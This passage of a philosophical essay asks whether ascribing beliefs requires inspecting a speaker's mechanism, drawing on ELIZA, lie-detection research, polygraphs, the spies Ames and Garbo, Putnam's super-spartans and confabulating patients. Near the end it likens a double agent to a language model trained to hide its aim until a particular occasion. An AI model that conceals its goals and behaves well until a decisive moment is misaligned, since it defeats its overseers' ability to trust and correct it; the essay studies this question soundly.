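The second family makes the mechanism relevant again when the finding is specific enough. Grzankowski and colleagues mention people whom ELIZA fooled after a few exchanges. Once these people learn that the program responds to key words, they should withdraw the beliefs they ascribed to it. The key-word explanation passes both tests, because it shows that the replies don't depend on any view about what the user said, and it predicts where they will go wrong. It describes the program's mechanism, although a user could also have discovered the reliance on key words by typing some nonsense about his father. General descriptions of the technology are not enough. On the default view, then, we don't have to inspect a speaker before ascribing beliefs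 to it, but a specific discovery about how it works can make us withdraw them.

Grzankowski and colleagues say less about another way the mechanism matters. Their example of an undemanding theory of belief is Fodor's. They propose that if language models meet the conditions of such a theory, we may legitimately ascribe beliefs to them in that lean sense, even if human belief involves a good deal more. But whether a model has the kind of inner state that Fodor requires depends on its internal workings. People's readiness to say that the model "thinks" the bridge is closed may justify a first ascription, and it puts the burden of argument on the doubter, but it cannot show that the state exists. If Fodor is right about belief, someone who examined the network and found no such state would have a defeater that no amount of sensible conversation with the model could answer. A follower of Dennett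 would doubt that the missing state matters unless it would have improved predictions of the model's behavior.

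## Detecting lies: does it require looking inside?

A liar depends on hearers who take people at their word. When he says that the bridge is closed, his listener wrongly presumes that he believes it. Bernard Williams argues in *Problems of the Self* (1973) that the ability to lie is part of what makes someone a believer, even though it seems to weaken the connection between what people say and what they believe. On his view, a speaker whose words could never mislead us about its beliefs would not have beliefs in the full sense.

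### A machine that cannot lie

In "Deciding to Believe", Williams lists five features of belief. Beliefs aim at truth, so a man who recognises that one of his beliefs is false thereby stops believing it. The simplest way to express a belief is to assert it. But people can keep their beliefs to themselves, and can assert things they do not believe. A belief can be based on other beliefs that are evidence for it. Finally, beliefs explain what people do, given what they are trying to achieve.

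Williams then imagines a machine that collects information through sensors, draws something like inferences from it, and prints the results. It even distinguishes claims from suppositions made for the sake of argument. Suppose a town uses one to report road closures. When the machine is in the state that corresponds to the bridge being closed, it prints "The bridge is closed" unless some part of it has broken. Williams calls this state a "B state" and denies that it is a belief, mainly because the machine cannot say anything other than what it has stored, or decide to say nothing. He also thinks the machine asserts things only in a reduced sense, since it never decides what to say.

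Surprisingly, Williams is willing to say that the machine *knows* things. He describes a woman who runs in to warn her lover that a man has heard about their affair from the gossip next door. "He knows," she says. It would be absurd for her lover to reply that gossip is a poor reason, so the man doesn't know. She means that the man has found out, through a chain of information that started somewhere near the facts. In this sense, the machine can find out that the bridge is closed, and a driver can learn it from the printout.

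The argument about belief is weaker than it looks, because the machine lacks more than the ability to lie. By Williams's account, it has only the first, second and fourth features. It isn't trying to achieve anything, so its states explain only what it prints. We can see which of these shortcomings matters by imagining a woman who cannot lie and blurts out what she thinks whenever anyone asks. When she thinks the bridge is closed, she sets out for the ferry and worries about being late. It would be very odd to deny that she believes the bridge is closed.

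Suppose an engineer adds a rule that makes the machine print, on Tuesdays, the opposite of what it has stored. Nobody would call it a liar. To lie, it would have to want the driver to think that the bridge was closed, and choose its words for that purpose. A machine that did this would have aims and some idea of what the driver thinks. The ability to lie is therefore very good evidence that a speaker has beliefs, but a speaker can have beliefs without it. Williams could reply that the blurting woman does not assert anything, since she never decides to speak. He may be right, but her walk to the ferry still shows what she believes.

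His fifth feature also helps explain why lies are hard to detect. What people do, like Karl's choice of the ferry, shows what they believe only if we know what they want, and speaking is an action too. The statement that the bridge is closed could come from a colleague who believes it and wants to inform us, or from a liar who believes the bridge is open and wants to mislead us. We can't tell which from the words alone, because a liar conceals his aim. Most people hope to see it in his face or hear it in his voice.

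### Judging by face and voice

American judges tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour when deciding whether he is truthful. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers and dissertations in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements. In a typical experiment, about forty people heard sixteen strangers each speak for just under a minute, and half of the statements were lies. Bond and DePaulo left out experiments in which the people judging had special training, used instruments or already knew the speakers.

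The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies. When they called a statement a lie, they were right about 56 per cent of the time. This ability is real, and by the usual statistical measure it is larger than most effects social psychologists study. But it is very little help in deciding whether a particular person is lying on a particular occasion.

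Hearing the speaker helps more than seeing him. People who judged statements from silent video scored 50.5 per cent, barely better than guessing, while those who could hear the speaker scored 53 or 54 per cent. Experience does not seem to help. In nineteen studies that gave the same statements to ordinary people and to professionals such as police officers and judges, the professionals did no better. Training may even do harm. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) report that people trained to spot signs of deception were less accurate and more confident than untrained people. There also does not seem to be a small group of gifted lie detectors. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that the best individual scores, about 75 per cent, were no higher than the luckiest of that many guessers would have scored.

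People may struggle to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few signs to find. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world expect liars to avoid eye contact. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond compared the two explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), using four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. In a 2014 meta-analysis, they estimated that even someone who combined the known signs in the best possible way would be right no more than about 70 per cent of the time. This suggests that a shortage of signs is a large part of the problem. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that psychologists have found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying despite decades of searching. In an experiment reported in *I Told You So!* (2026), people who read a transcript judged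 four lies and four truths about as well as people who watched the speakers on video with sound.

Bond and DePaulo report that detection rates stay within a few points of 50 per cent even for lies with serious consequences, including lies told by murderers, and not just for harmless lies told by students who have no reason to look guilty. Speakers who badly need to be believed, as an innocent defendant presumably does, look less honest whether or not they are lying. On silent video, judges took 54 per cent of speakers with little at stake to be truthful, but only 47 per cent of speakers who had a strong reason to want to be believed.

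Outside the laboratory, people don't usually lie half the time. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data partly because experimenters nearly always use equal numbers of lies and truths. If only 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, a listener with the average abilities Bond and DePaulo found would correctly identify 47 of the lies, but would also call about 350 of the 900 truths lies. Her overall accuracy would rise to about 60 per cent, because she is better at recognizing truths, but about seven in eight of her accusations of lying would be wrong.

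### How lies come to light

In these experiments, a judge has only one statement and the speaker's manner to assess. The judge can't check the statement, ask anyone else about it, or wait to see what the speaker does next. Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002) wondered whether people detect lies this way outside the laboratory. According to Sanchez, Park's team asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they found out.

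The students seldom mentioned anything that the liar had done while lying. According to Bond and DePaulo's summary, discovering the lie took days, weeks or even months, and involved physical evidence or other people. Some liars confessed, and other lies conflicted with something the student already knew. The man who lied about the bridge could be caught the same way. His listener might hear from a neighbour who drove across at noon, or see a photograph of the liar on the far bank, without having noticed anything odd in his behaviour.

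The study covers only lies that the students detected and still remembered, so it cannot be used to estimate how many lies people never discover, or how many small ones they notice at once and forget. But it does show that when people learn of a lie, they usually do so from wider conduct and from the facts the lie was about.

A listener who learns of a lie from a confession is still relying on the speaker's word. This is often reasonable, because someone who admits to lying has usually lost any advantage he hoped for and has little reason to lie about having lied. But confessions can be false. Five teenagers confessed to the rape of a young woman in New York's Central Park in 1989. Courts convicted all of them, then cleared them in 2002 after a convicted rapist confessed from prison and DNA confirmed his story. His confession was better evidence than theirs because independent evidence supported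 it.

Levine explains both the laboratory results and Park's findings with his truth-default theory. On this theory, people normally take what they hear to be honest without considering that it might be a lie. They become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie or a warning from a third party. *In their own words*, which examines how victims and near victims of fraud noticed the deception, similarly describes people as initially presuming honesty. This presumption usually serves them well, since most people tell the truth most of the time.

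Levine's theory of what hearers do fits well with Burge's principle about what they are entitled to do. The events that make Levine's hearers suspicious are mostly what a philosopher would call defeaters, and like defeaters they are specific. Resolving to be more suspicious in general does not make people better at catching liars. Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where judges recognised more of the lies, they generally recognised fewer of the truths. A listener who decides to distrust everyone will catch the man who lied about the bridge, but will also take the colleague for a liar. She would do better to ask which of them has a motive to make her late.

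### What a polygraph records

A polygraph records several bodily processes, usually including heart rate, breathing and sweating, while an examiner asks questions. In one common procedure, the examiner mixes questions about a crime with questions that would make almost anyone uneasy, such as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" He expects a guilty person to react more strongly to the questions about the crime, and an innocent person to react more strongly to the others. He then infers from the charts whether the person is lying.

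Inferring a lie from bodily responses requires a reliable connection between the two, and the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found little reason to expect one. Fear of exposure can make the heart beat faster, but so can fear of being wrongly accused. There is evidence that truthful people may react much as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty.

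Even so, polygraph tests do better than people who judge by face and voice. A National Research Council committee used 57 studies to measure the tests' accuracy. In most of them, some volunteers took part in a mock crime and then denied it, while others denied it truthfully. The median accuracy index across 52 sets of laboratory results was 0.86. The index runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test, so 0.86 means that a randomly chosen liar's charts would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's 86 per cent of the time. The committee concluded that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truths "well above chance, though well below perfection", provided the people tested have not learned how to beat them.

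The committee thought these figures were almost certainly too high for real investigations. A volunteer who steals an envelope at a psychologist's request has very little to lose, and laboratory researchers can keep conditions far more uniform than the police can. Studies of real cases have a different weakness, because researchers must find out independently who was lying. Suppose examiners press everyone who fails the test until some of them confess, and send home everyone who passes. The confessions will confirm many of the failed tests, but a guilty man who passes says nothing, so the examiner's mistake never appears in the records.

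This also helps explain some examiners' confidence. An article from the Center for Inquiry (2005) mentions one who told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had never been shown to have made a mistake. The article observes that examiners usually give the test when other evidence is weak. In such cases, often nothing could show that the examiner was wrong.

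People can also deliberately change their polygraph charts by physical or mental means, and the committee found that some of these methods can work in the laboratory. It worried most about people with strong motives and professional help, and spies have passed polygraph tests.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The United States Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, used polygraphs to screen its employees for spies. A screening test isn't about a particular incident, so the examiner has to ask something broad like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An employee may not be sure what counts, so she may think she is lying when her answer is true, or think her answer is true when it is false.

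The National Research Council illustrated a further difficulty by imagining 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the research suggests. An examiner can choose how suspicious a chart must look for an employee to fail. Lowering that threshold catches more spies but also fails more innocent people.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare innocent people |
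|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the low threshold, 1,606 people fail and eight of them are spies, so the chance that someone who fails is a spy is about one in two hundred. With the high threshold, only 41 people fail and about one in twenty of them is a spy, but eight of the ten spies keep their jobs and their access to secrets. The high threshold gives the right result for more than 99.5 per cent of employees, but a test that passed everyone would be right for 99.9 per cent.

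At the low threshold, 80 per cent of spies and 16 per cent of innocent people fail the test. Spies are five times as likely to fail, so a failed test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by five. Before the test, the odds are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Afterwards they are 5 to 999, which is still very low. A second failure would multiply them by five again only if the test's mistakes were independent, and someone who failed the first time because she was nervous will probably be nervous the second time.

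If the same test, with the same threshold, is given to a hundred burglary suspects, half of whom took part, forty of the guilty and eight of the innocent will fail, so a person who fails is guilty five times out of six. The test is no more accurate than before. A person who fails is more likely to be guilty because the police had already narrowed the search to likely suspects by asking who had been near the house, had a key and had tried to sell the silver. How much we can learn from the polygraph depends heavily on what we already know from people's wider conduct.

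The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It allowed that screening might still deter spies and prompt some confessions, but attributed these effects to people's belief in the test rather than its accuracy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. Testing fewer people means fewer false accusations, but a failed test becomes better evidence of spying only if the smaller group contains a higher proportion of spies.

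### Recognition tests and brain scans

The concealed information test, which the psychologist David Lykken introduced in 1959 as the guilty knowledge test, uses some of the same recordings to test instead whether a suspect recognises details of a crime. Suppose a burglar stole a silver teapot and the police have told nobody what is missing. An examiner reads out five items, such as a clock, a teapot, a camera, a violin and a painting, and measures how much the suspect sweats after each. The thief should react most strongly to the teapot because he recognises it, whereas an innocent person doesn't know which item was stolen.

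With this method we can estimate how often innocent people will fail by chance. If the items are equally striking, an innocent suspect has one chance in five of reacting most strongly to the correct one. Suppose the examiner asks six such questions and fails anyone who reacts most strongly to the correct answer at least four times. Fewer than two innocent people in a hundred will fail by chance. We can't make a similar calculation for the usual polygraph test, because nobody can say in advance how much an innocent person will worry about an accusation.

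But the concealed information test detects recognition, not lying. A suspect can recognise something without saying anything false, or anything at all. A neighbour who saw the thief leave with the teapot would recognise it too, as would anyone who had read about it in a newspaper. The test also cannot help to screen ten thousand employees when nobody knows whether anyone has stolen a secret, because the examiner has no details of a theft to ask about.

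Brain imaging seems to offer a more direct way to detect lies. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which indicate roughly which parts of the brain have become more active. In a typical experiment, researchers give a volunteer a playing card, then scan her brain while showing her a series of cards. They tell her to deny having her own card and to answer truthfully about the rest. They then subtract the activity during her true answers from the activity during her lies. Such studies have often found extra activity during lies in parts of the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in holding back one response to give another.

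The difference could come from lying, from holding back an obvious answer, or from noticing the one card that matters. A truthful person who struggles to give an unwelcome answer may show a similar difference, and a liar who has told his story a hundred times may show none because he no longer has to hold back the truth. The volunteer also isn't deceiving the researchers, since they told her what to say. She is more like Moran's student, who recites an account he doesn't believe to a teacher who knows he is only reciting it. An average difference across twenty volunteers may also be too small or too variable to classify any one of them.

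In 2003 the National Research Council found some alternatives to the polygraph promising, but none had outperformed it. The Center for Inquiry's article is more hopeful about certain brain measurements, because the responses are so quick and automatic that people may find them harder to control. That would make them harder to fake, but researchers would still need to show what people were responding to.

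### Why a lie detector is not a belief detector

An instrument without any of these faults would light up whenever a speaker says something he takes to be false, and at no other time. If the liar says that the bridge is closed and the light comes on, we can infer that he does not believe it is closed. The instrument would be very useful, but we could learn about his beliefs only by combining its signal with his words, so we would learn nothing if he stayed silent. The light would not come on for the patient who honestly gives the nurse one false explanation after another. It would come on for Moran's repressed coward if he called himself a coward, although he would be reporting a belief that he really has.

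Actual instruments are much further from belief. They record fear, recognition or effort, each of which can occur in someone who is telling the truth. Researchers can connect these with lying only because they arranged the lies themselves or confirmed them by other means. The instruments are also designed to detect something that changes when a person lies, but the liar's belief that the bridge is open stays the same when he tells his listener that it is closed, when he tells a friend on the telephone that he will be across in five minutes, and when he drives onto it. To measure that belief, an instrument would have to detect a state that was present on all three occasions and helped to explain what he did on each, which none of the instruments described here is designed to do.

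## Double agents and pretence that lasts for years

The man who lied about the bridge was easy to catch because the rest of his conduct did not fit what he said. A double agent also says things he doesn't believe, but he makes most of his conduct agree with them. He attends meetings, writes reports and celebrates his colleagues' successes as a loyal officer would, and he may keep this up until he retires.

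A double agent is a harder case for interpretationists than an ordinary liar. When a liar says a bridge is closed and then drives across it, the belief that the bridge is open explains both actions far better than any other belief would. But two quite different sets of beliefs and aims may each explain everything anyone has seen a double agent do.

### One record and two explanations

Suppose an intelligence officer gives his superiors an accurate report on a rival country's troops. He may believe in his own country's cause and want it to win. Or he may believe in the rival's cause, want the rival to win, and think he will be most useful to it if his superiors trust him. Both explanations fit the report. They also predict the same later conduct, because the disloyal officer is trying to do whatever a loyal one would, as long as he knows what that is and makes no mistakes.

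The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach used a related point against behaviourism, that what someone does depends on his beliefs as well as his desires. In Block's account, someone who wants an ice cream cone will take the one you offer only if he doesn't suspect it is a tube of axle grease. A man may also groan because he is in pain, or because he feels nothing and badly wants to seem to be in pain. Interpretationists accept this, and rely on a long series of choices to rule out most of the alternatives, as they would with Karl. But a long series does not help if every choice in it fits both explanations.

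Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. If the officer's superiors think the odds are 99 to 1 that he is loyal, and he would have sent this week's report whether he was loyal or not, the odds are still 99 to 1 after they read it, and after a hundred such reports. His superiors may feel that they know him better every year, although they have learned nothing about his loyalty.

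Loyalty is the simpler explanation of what the officer does, because a pretender needs both a hidden aim and a constant idea of what a loyal officer would do. This is a good reason not to suspect every colleague, but it gives the wrong answer about a real double agent. Interpretationists who looked only at the observed record would have to call him loyal, so they must also count what he does when nobody is watching and what he would do in other circumstances.

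### Aldrich Ames's lunches

On 16 April 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and handed over an envelope for the senior KGB officer there, offering information and asking for $50,000. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) describes how he kept spying until the FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994, almost nine years later. At one meeting in June 1985 he identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. Ten of the sources he betrayed lost their lives.

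Ames met Soviet officials openly, because the CIA had approved his contacts with embassy staff so that he could look for possible recruits. His colleagues thought this was the purpose of his lunches with Sergey Chuvakhin, a diplomat who was carrying documents and cash between Ames and the KGB. A CIA official told the Senate committee that Ames had to make the operation look good enough to continue, but not so good that someone else would want to take it over. Other things his colleagues noticed also had two explanations.

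| What colleagues noticed | If he was loyal | If he was spying |
|---|---|---|
| He often met Soviet officials | He hoped to recruit them | He was delivering documents |
| He didn't report all the meetings | He was always behind with his paperwork | He had something to hide |
| He asked about cases outside his job | He liked to keep up with the work | He was collecting secrets to sell |
| He paid cash for a $540,000 house | His wife's family was rich | The KGB was paying him |

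Ames passed two CIA polygraph tests during these years. In 1986 his body reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He said that people in his division naturally worried about this, and that someone might approach him in Rome, where he was about to work. The examiner accepted the explanation, repeated the questions and passed him. In 1991 he showed no reaction when asked whether he was working for a foreign service, but he reacted to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners. Four days later another examiner repeated the test and found nothing wrong. The result made the investigators less suspicious of him. Some polygraph examiners later argued that their colleagues had been too friendly, so Ames had not been afraid of being caught.

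Ames's money exposed him. In November 1989 a colleague who knew that his wife's family was not wealthy reported that the couple were living beyond their means. The inquiry went slowly, and nobody took over when the investigator left for a two-month training course. In 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very little information, that the family was well off after all. But in 1992 investigators obtained Ames's bank records and found that many of the deposits matched his lunches with Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat. Rich relatives or even emerald smuggling could have explained the money, but not the timing of those deposits.

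The FBI then tapped his telephone and searched his house and rubbish. It found messages he had written to the KGB, and heard him and his wife discussing his secret meetings. The decisive evidence therefore came from his wider conduct, including what he said and wrote in private, and nobody had to examine his brain to get it. Ames had staged only the conduct he expected the CIA to examine, and he was careless even about that. On a work trip in 1993 he let his boss play games on his laptop, where the boss came across secret cables and a file named "VLAD", Ames's name for one of his KGB contacts.

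This evidence showed what Ames was doing, but left his reasons less clear. He said he had planned to trick the KGB just once, by selling it the names of supposed CIA sources who he thought were already working for it. A month after he had his $50,000, he gave away genuine sources without being asked. He could not explain why, and compared himself to a sleepwalker. An interpretationist might say that he had no settled aim at the time. A representationalist is more likely to think that some particular state led him to do it, even if he could no longer say what it was.

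### What Garbo's handlers could see

Juan Pujol was a Spaniard who loathed Nazism. The British security service, MI5, says in *Agent GARBO* that he tried to contact the British authorities three times in 1941 and they turned him away each time. So he went to German intelligence in Madrid, posed as a fanatical Nazi on his way to London, and let them train him as a spy. He then moved to Lisbon and wrote reports that he pretended to send from England, using a guidebook and some library magazines. In one he claimed that there were men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine, and the Germans saw nothing odd in this. In April 1942 he came to London to work for MI5 under the code name Garbo.

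His German handlers could not watch him at work. They had 315 long letters, which he wrote with his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, and later many radio messages. They also had reports from 27 agents he claimed to have recruited, all invented by him and Harris. The Germans could check whether the reports turned out to be true, so MI5 made sure that some did. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of the imaginary agents reported a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked before the landings but arrived too late to be useful. A loyal spy whose letters travelled slowly could have sent the same report, and the Germans were delighted with it.

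Even Pujol's most important falsehood did not give him away. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, he told the Germans that the landing was a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais, further north. That attack never came, but a loyal spy might have made the same mistake, because the Allies had invented an entire army in the south-east of England. At the end of July his handlers told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross, and in December the British gave him an MBE.

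MI5 needed to know whether the Germans really believed Pujol. Their thanks were weak evidence, since officers who had seen through him might have kept thanking him to learn what the British wanted them to think. But British codebreakers could read the messages that German intelligence officers sent one another. According to Thames & Hudson, the codebreakers had noticed Pujol in the winter of 1941, when messages between Madrid and Berlin mentioned a spy in Britain who was making many false claims. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, eventually realised that this spy was the man who kept offering to work for the British. The messages were also good evidence of his loyalties, because he had been misleading the Germans without knowing that anyone in Britain could see it.

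According to Paperless Archives' *World War II*, a small section of MI5 later analysed the decoded German messages. Madrid passed Pujol's reports on to Berlin, so MI5 could compare the reports it had sent with the Germans' messages to each other. A 1944 file in the National Archives in London contains this comparison. German troop movements were a further check. Two armoured and nineteen infantry divisions stayed in the Pas de Calais through July and August.

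The decisive evidence that the Germans believed Pujol came from their intercepted messages and their army's actions. The messages gave MI5 something like access to the inside of German intelligence, but not to anyone's thoughts. Reading them was like overhearing a liar's telephone call to a friend. An officer in Madrid might have exaggerated his faith in Pujol to impress Berlin, and if the Germans had known that the British were reading the messages, they could have written them to mislead the British.

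### Pain that nobody shows

Ames and Pujol each showed somebody their real loyalties, but the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined people who hide their pain from everyone all their lives. He was arguing against logical behaviourism, the view that to talk about someone's pain is just to talk about what that person does or would do.

Putnam begins with "super-spartans", who think it important never to show pain. The adults have trained themselves not to wince or groan, and they mention their pain only in calm, pleasant voices. A behaviourist might say that we can tell they feel pain because their children cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born with their parents' ideals and self-control. Then one adult abandons these ideals, begins to wince as we do, and tells us that his pains are no worse than before. Putnam finds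 it absurd that the behaviourist would have to say that this man has shown that his people can feel pain, and that it would have been improper to ascribe pain to any of them if he had never lived.

Putnam then imagines "super-super-spartans", who do not even talk about pain and pretend not to know what it is. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, so he keeps quiet and looks comfortable. Putnam concludes that no statement about behaviour follows from the fact that someone is in pain, not even one about what the person will probably do, because pain leads to behaviour only together with other beliefs and desires. He compares pain to polio, which causes symptoms but is distinct from them. When doctors found that some patients with every symptom of polio did not have the virus, they decided that those patients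 had never had the disease.

The paper *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* replies that most behaviourists claimed only that a state of mind makes a discoverable difference to how someone is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain must behave in the same obvious way. The silent sufferer's pain seems to make such a difference, since he would presumably scream if he stopped thinking it disgraceful to do so. Interpretationists can give the same reply, and add that Putnam's convert shows this sort of difference.

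If there were no convert, Putnam suggests, we could examine the super-super-spartans' brains. Finding the electrical pattern that accompanies pain in us would not be enough, because their brains might work differently. But suppose scientists discovered brain waves they could decode into English, and the decoded words matched our own silent thoughts. If the same method turned the super-super-spartans' waves into complaints about pain, this could hardly be chance. Putnam thinks we could then reasonably conclude that they were in pain, just as astronomers infer that there is cadmium in the sun without going there.

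He also describes what would change our minds. Scientists might discover a second kind of wave, found only in the super-super-spartans, which decoded into gloating about having fooled us with the first kind. We would then have a reason to doubt our reading of their brains. Evidence from inside a speaker can also be misleading, but we would need a specific discovery like this one to distrust it.

### An agent who would never defect

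An agent might live his whole life without a safe chance to help the side he secretly supports. Interpretationists can still say that he supported that side if he would have crossed the border had it been safe, or told the truth to a friend he trusted completely. Likewise, a vase packed in cotton wool for a century is still fragile, even though nobody ever drops it.

A more unusual double agent would not defect in any circumstances. He would not cross the border even if it were safe, or confess to his closest friend, and if war broke out he would fight the rival as hard as anyone. Most interpretationists would say that he has no hidden loyalty, because ascribing one would not explain or predict anything. A representationalist would want to know what happens inside him. Perhaps he represents the rival's victory as his goal and decides what to do by working out how a loyal officer would behave.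 A loyal officer doesn't make decisions this way, so the two would differ internally even if they behaved identically.

This answer is convincing only if the hidden goal has some influence. If the agent keeps up the pretence because he thinks it will help the rival, he should stop when he learns that it is hurting the rival, so there is a circumstance in which he would act differently. If he would carry on regardless, the goal does not guide him, and it is not clear why we should call it loyalty. Fodor himself distinguishes a belief from a hope by the role each plays, so he cannot easily call a state with no influence loyalty.

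A representationalist could reply that something might stop the goal from ever having its effect. Suppose the agent freezes with terror whenever he is about to do anything for the rival, even in complete safety. He still seems loyal to the rival, though he never helps it. An interpretationist will say that he would help if he were less afraid, but that answer separates his loyalty from his terror, which is already a claim about his inner workings. Lewis could accept that claim, because on his view the agent might be in the state that makes most people help the rival, even though it doesn't have its usual effect on him.

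Pain suits Putnam's purposes better than loyalty would have, because a pain that could never affect what anyone did would still hurt. Someone might feel a secret pang whenever the rival lost a battle, but if they would never do anything for the rival, they are perhaps sentimental about it rather than loyal to it.

### Situations that nobody can watch or stage

With real agents, both views expect a difference in conduct somewhere, but it is hard to see in time. Planting a false document on a suspected officer will reveal nothing if the rival service is careful enough not to act on it. In late 1985 the CIA tested whether the KGB had broken into its communications and saw no reaction, but Ames had been carrying the documents out of the building by hand.

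In early 1994 the FBI still hoped to catch Aldrich Ames handing over secrets, but his job at the CIA was about to take him to a conference in Moscow. The FBI thought that postponing the trip again would alert him, so it arrested him without waiting any longer.

Pujol's handlers had a worse problem, because they most needed to know whether he would tell them the truth about the invasion of France, and they could not stage an invasion to find out. His earlier reports were little help, because an agent who means to deceive you once, when it matters most, has good reason to be accurate until then. A reliable way to read his loyalties would have helped them more than another five hundred messages. The same would be true of a language model trained to hide its aim until a particular occasion.

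Evidence from inside an agent is therefore most valuable when his hidden aim would show only in situations that nobody can observe or safely create. But the method for reading that evidence must also work on people who are trying to hide something. Putnam's scientists could check their decoding on people who would say what they were thinking, but no one can trust a double agent to confirm a result. Researchers can test a method on agents whom other evidence has already exposed, though they may then see what they expect to see. In June 1993, after investigators had matched Ames's bank deposits to his lunches with a Soviet diplomat, the FBI re-examined his 1986 polygraph charts and found significant signs of deception about disclosing secrets, which the CIA's examiner had apparently missed.

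## Brain damage: speech without belief, and understanding without speech

Unlike a double agent, who knows what he believes and hides it, people with certain kinds of brain damage don't want to mislead anyone. Yet their listeners sometimes stop taking them at their word, and so give up part of the personal stance. If listeners stop because of what doctors find in the patient's brain, then in everyday life we already give evidence about the mechanism more weight than what the speaker says. But they may stop because of what the patient says and does, and learn about the brain only afterwards.

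### Mrs T and President McKinley

Mrs T worked for Stephen Stich's family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she still liked to recount it and explain how it had changed American politics. In her seventies her memory began to fail. She forgot recent events first, then the difference between the Senate and the House, and eventually who George Washington was.

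*Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (Stich, 1983) describes a conversation Stich had with her a few weeks before she died. When he asked what had happened to McKinley, she replied that he "was assassinated". But she could not say whether McKinley was alive or dead. She did not know what an assassination was, whether it killed people, or what dying was, and she couldn't tell Stich whether she had died herself. When he asked about McKinley again, she gave the same answer.

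Nearly everyone who hears Stich's story says that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. Someone who believes this can draw at least a few conclusions from it, such as that McKinley is dead and that somebody killed him, but Mrs T could draw none. Her sentence had once expressed a belief because she had many other beliefs about killing, death and presidents, and it stopped expressing that belief when she lost the others. Philosophers call this dependence of one belief on many others *holism*.

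Stich uses the case to argue against a version of representationalism. He imagines that our beliefs are sentences on a tiny screen in the head, and that Mrs T's illness wiped the screen until "McKinley was assassinated" stood almost alone. The sentence has not changed, and if someone restored the rest of the screen, it would again lead her to conclude that McKinley is dead. So if a belief is identified by what it *would* do in combination with other beliefs, she still has this one. If Stich is right, a scientist who found the sentence intact in her head would ascribe a belief she had lost, while anyone could discover the loss by asking her a few simple questions.

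A representationalist might reply that Mrs T still believed something, perhaps that the words "McKinley was assassinated" are true. Many people believe that E = mc² in roughly this way. When Stich's eight-year-old son said it, Stich was strongly inclined to think the boy's belief was very different from the one he would express with the same words if he became a scientist. It is hard to say how much physics the boy would have to learn to share the scientist's belief. But Mrs T had so few related beliefs left that the lack of a precise boundary hardly matters in her case.

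Stich admits that he has idealised the story by setting aside the other abilities that people with such illnesses usually lose along with memory. If Mrs T could no longer reason either, the sentence in her head might no longer have led her to any conclusions, and a defender of the theory he attacks could agree that her belief was gone. He also warns that people's intuitions about what someone believes change with how the question is put. These are good reasons not to rest a case against representationalism on Mrs T alone. Even so, Stich found out that something was wrong by asking her what she meant.

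### False memories that patients act on

The patient who tells the nurse that the bridge is closed still understands her own words. If asked, she can explain that cars can't cross and people will have to take the ferry. Her claim is false but makes sense, so a listener may never notice that she is confabulating.

Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that most confabulations are plausible. Patients typically mistake a habit or a repeated experience for a particular event. In the studies they review, bizarre stories made up less than 5 per cent of confabulations. One patient, MG, was waiting for a brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital that day with a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The radiologist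 suspected nothing, but the friend did not exist and MG had come alone. The scan could not have revealed this, even if it showed damage to his brain.

Dalla Barba and La Corte also compare two women who described how their illnesses began. One, aged 67, said that she had such a sore throat that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother called the doctor. The other said that she woke with a bad headache, vomited and couldn't keep her eyes open. The first woman's age makes it obvious that her account is false, but we couldn't tell which was false from the accounts alone.

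Some patients act as anyone who believed such a story would. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist in hospital after a blood vessel burst in her brain. She was convinced that she worked there, and kept walking out of her therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. The best explanation of the psychiatrist's behaviour is that she believed she had patients waiting. Once we know the facts, we should reject what she says about her job but still take her to believe it, as with the colleague who read last year's notice about the bridge.

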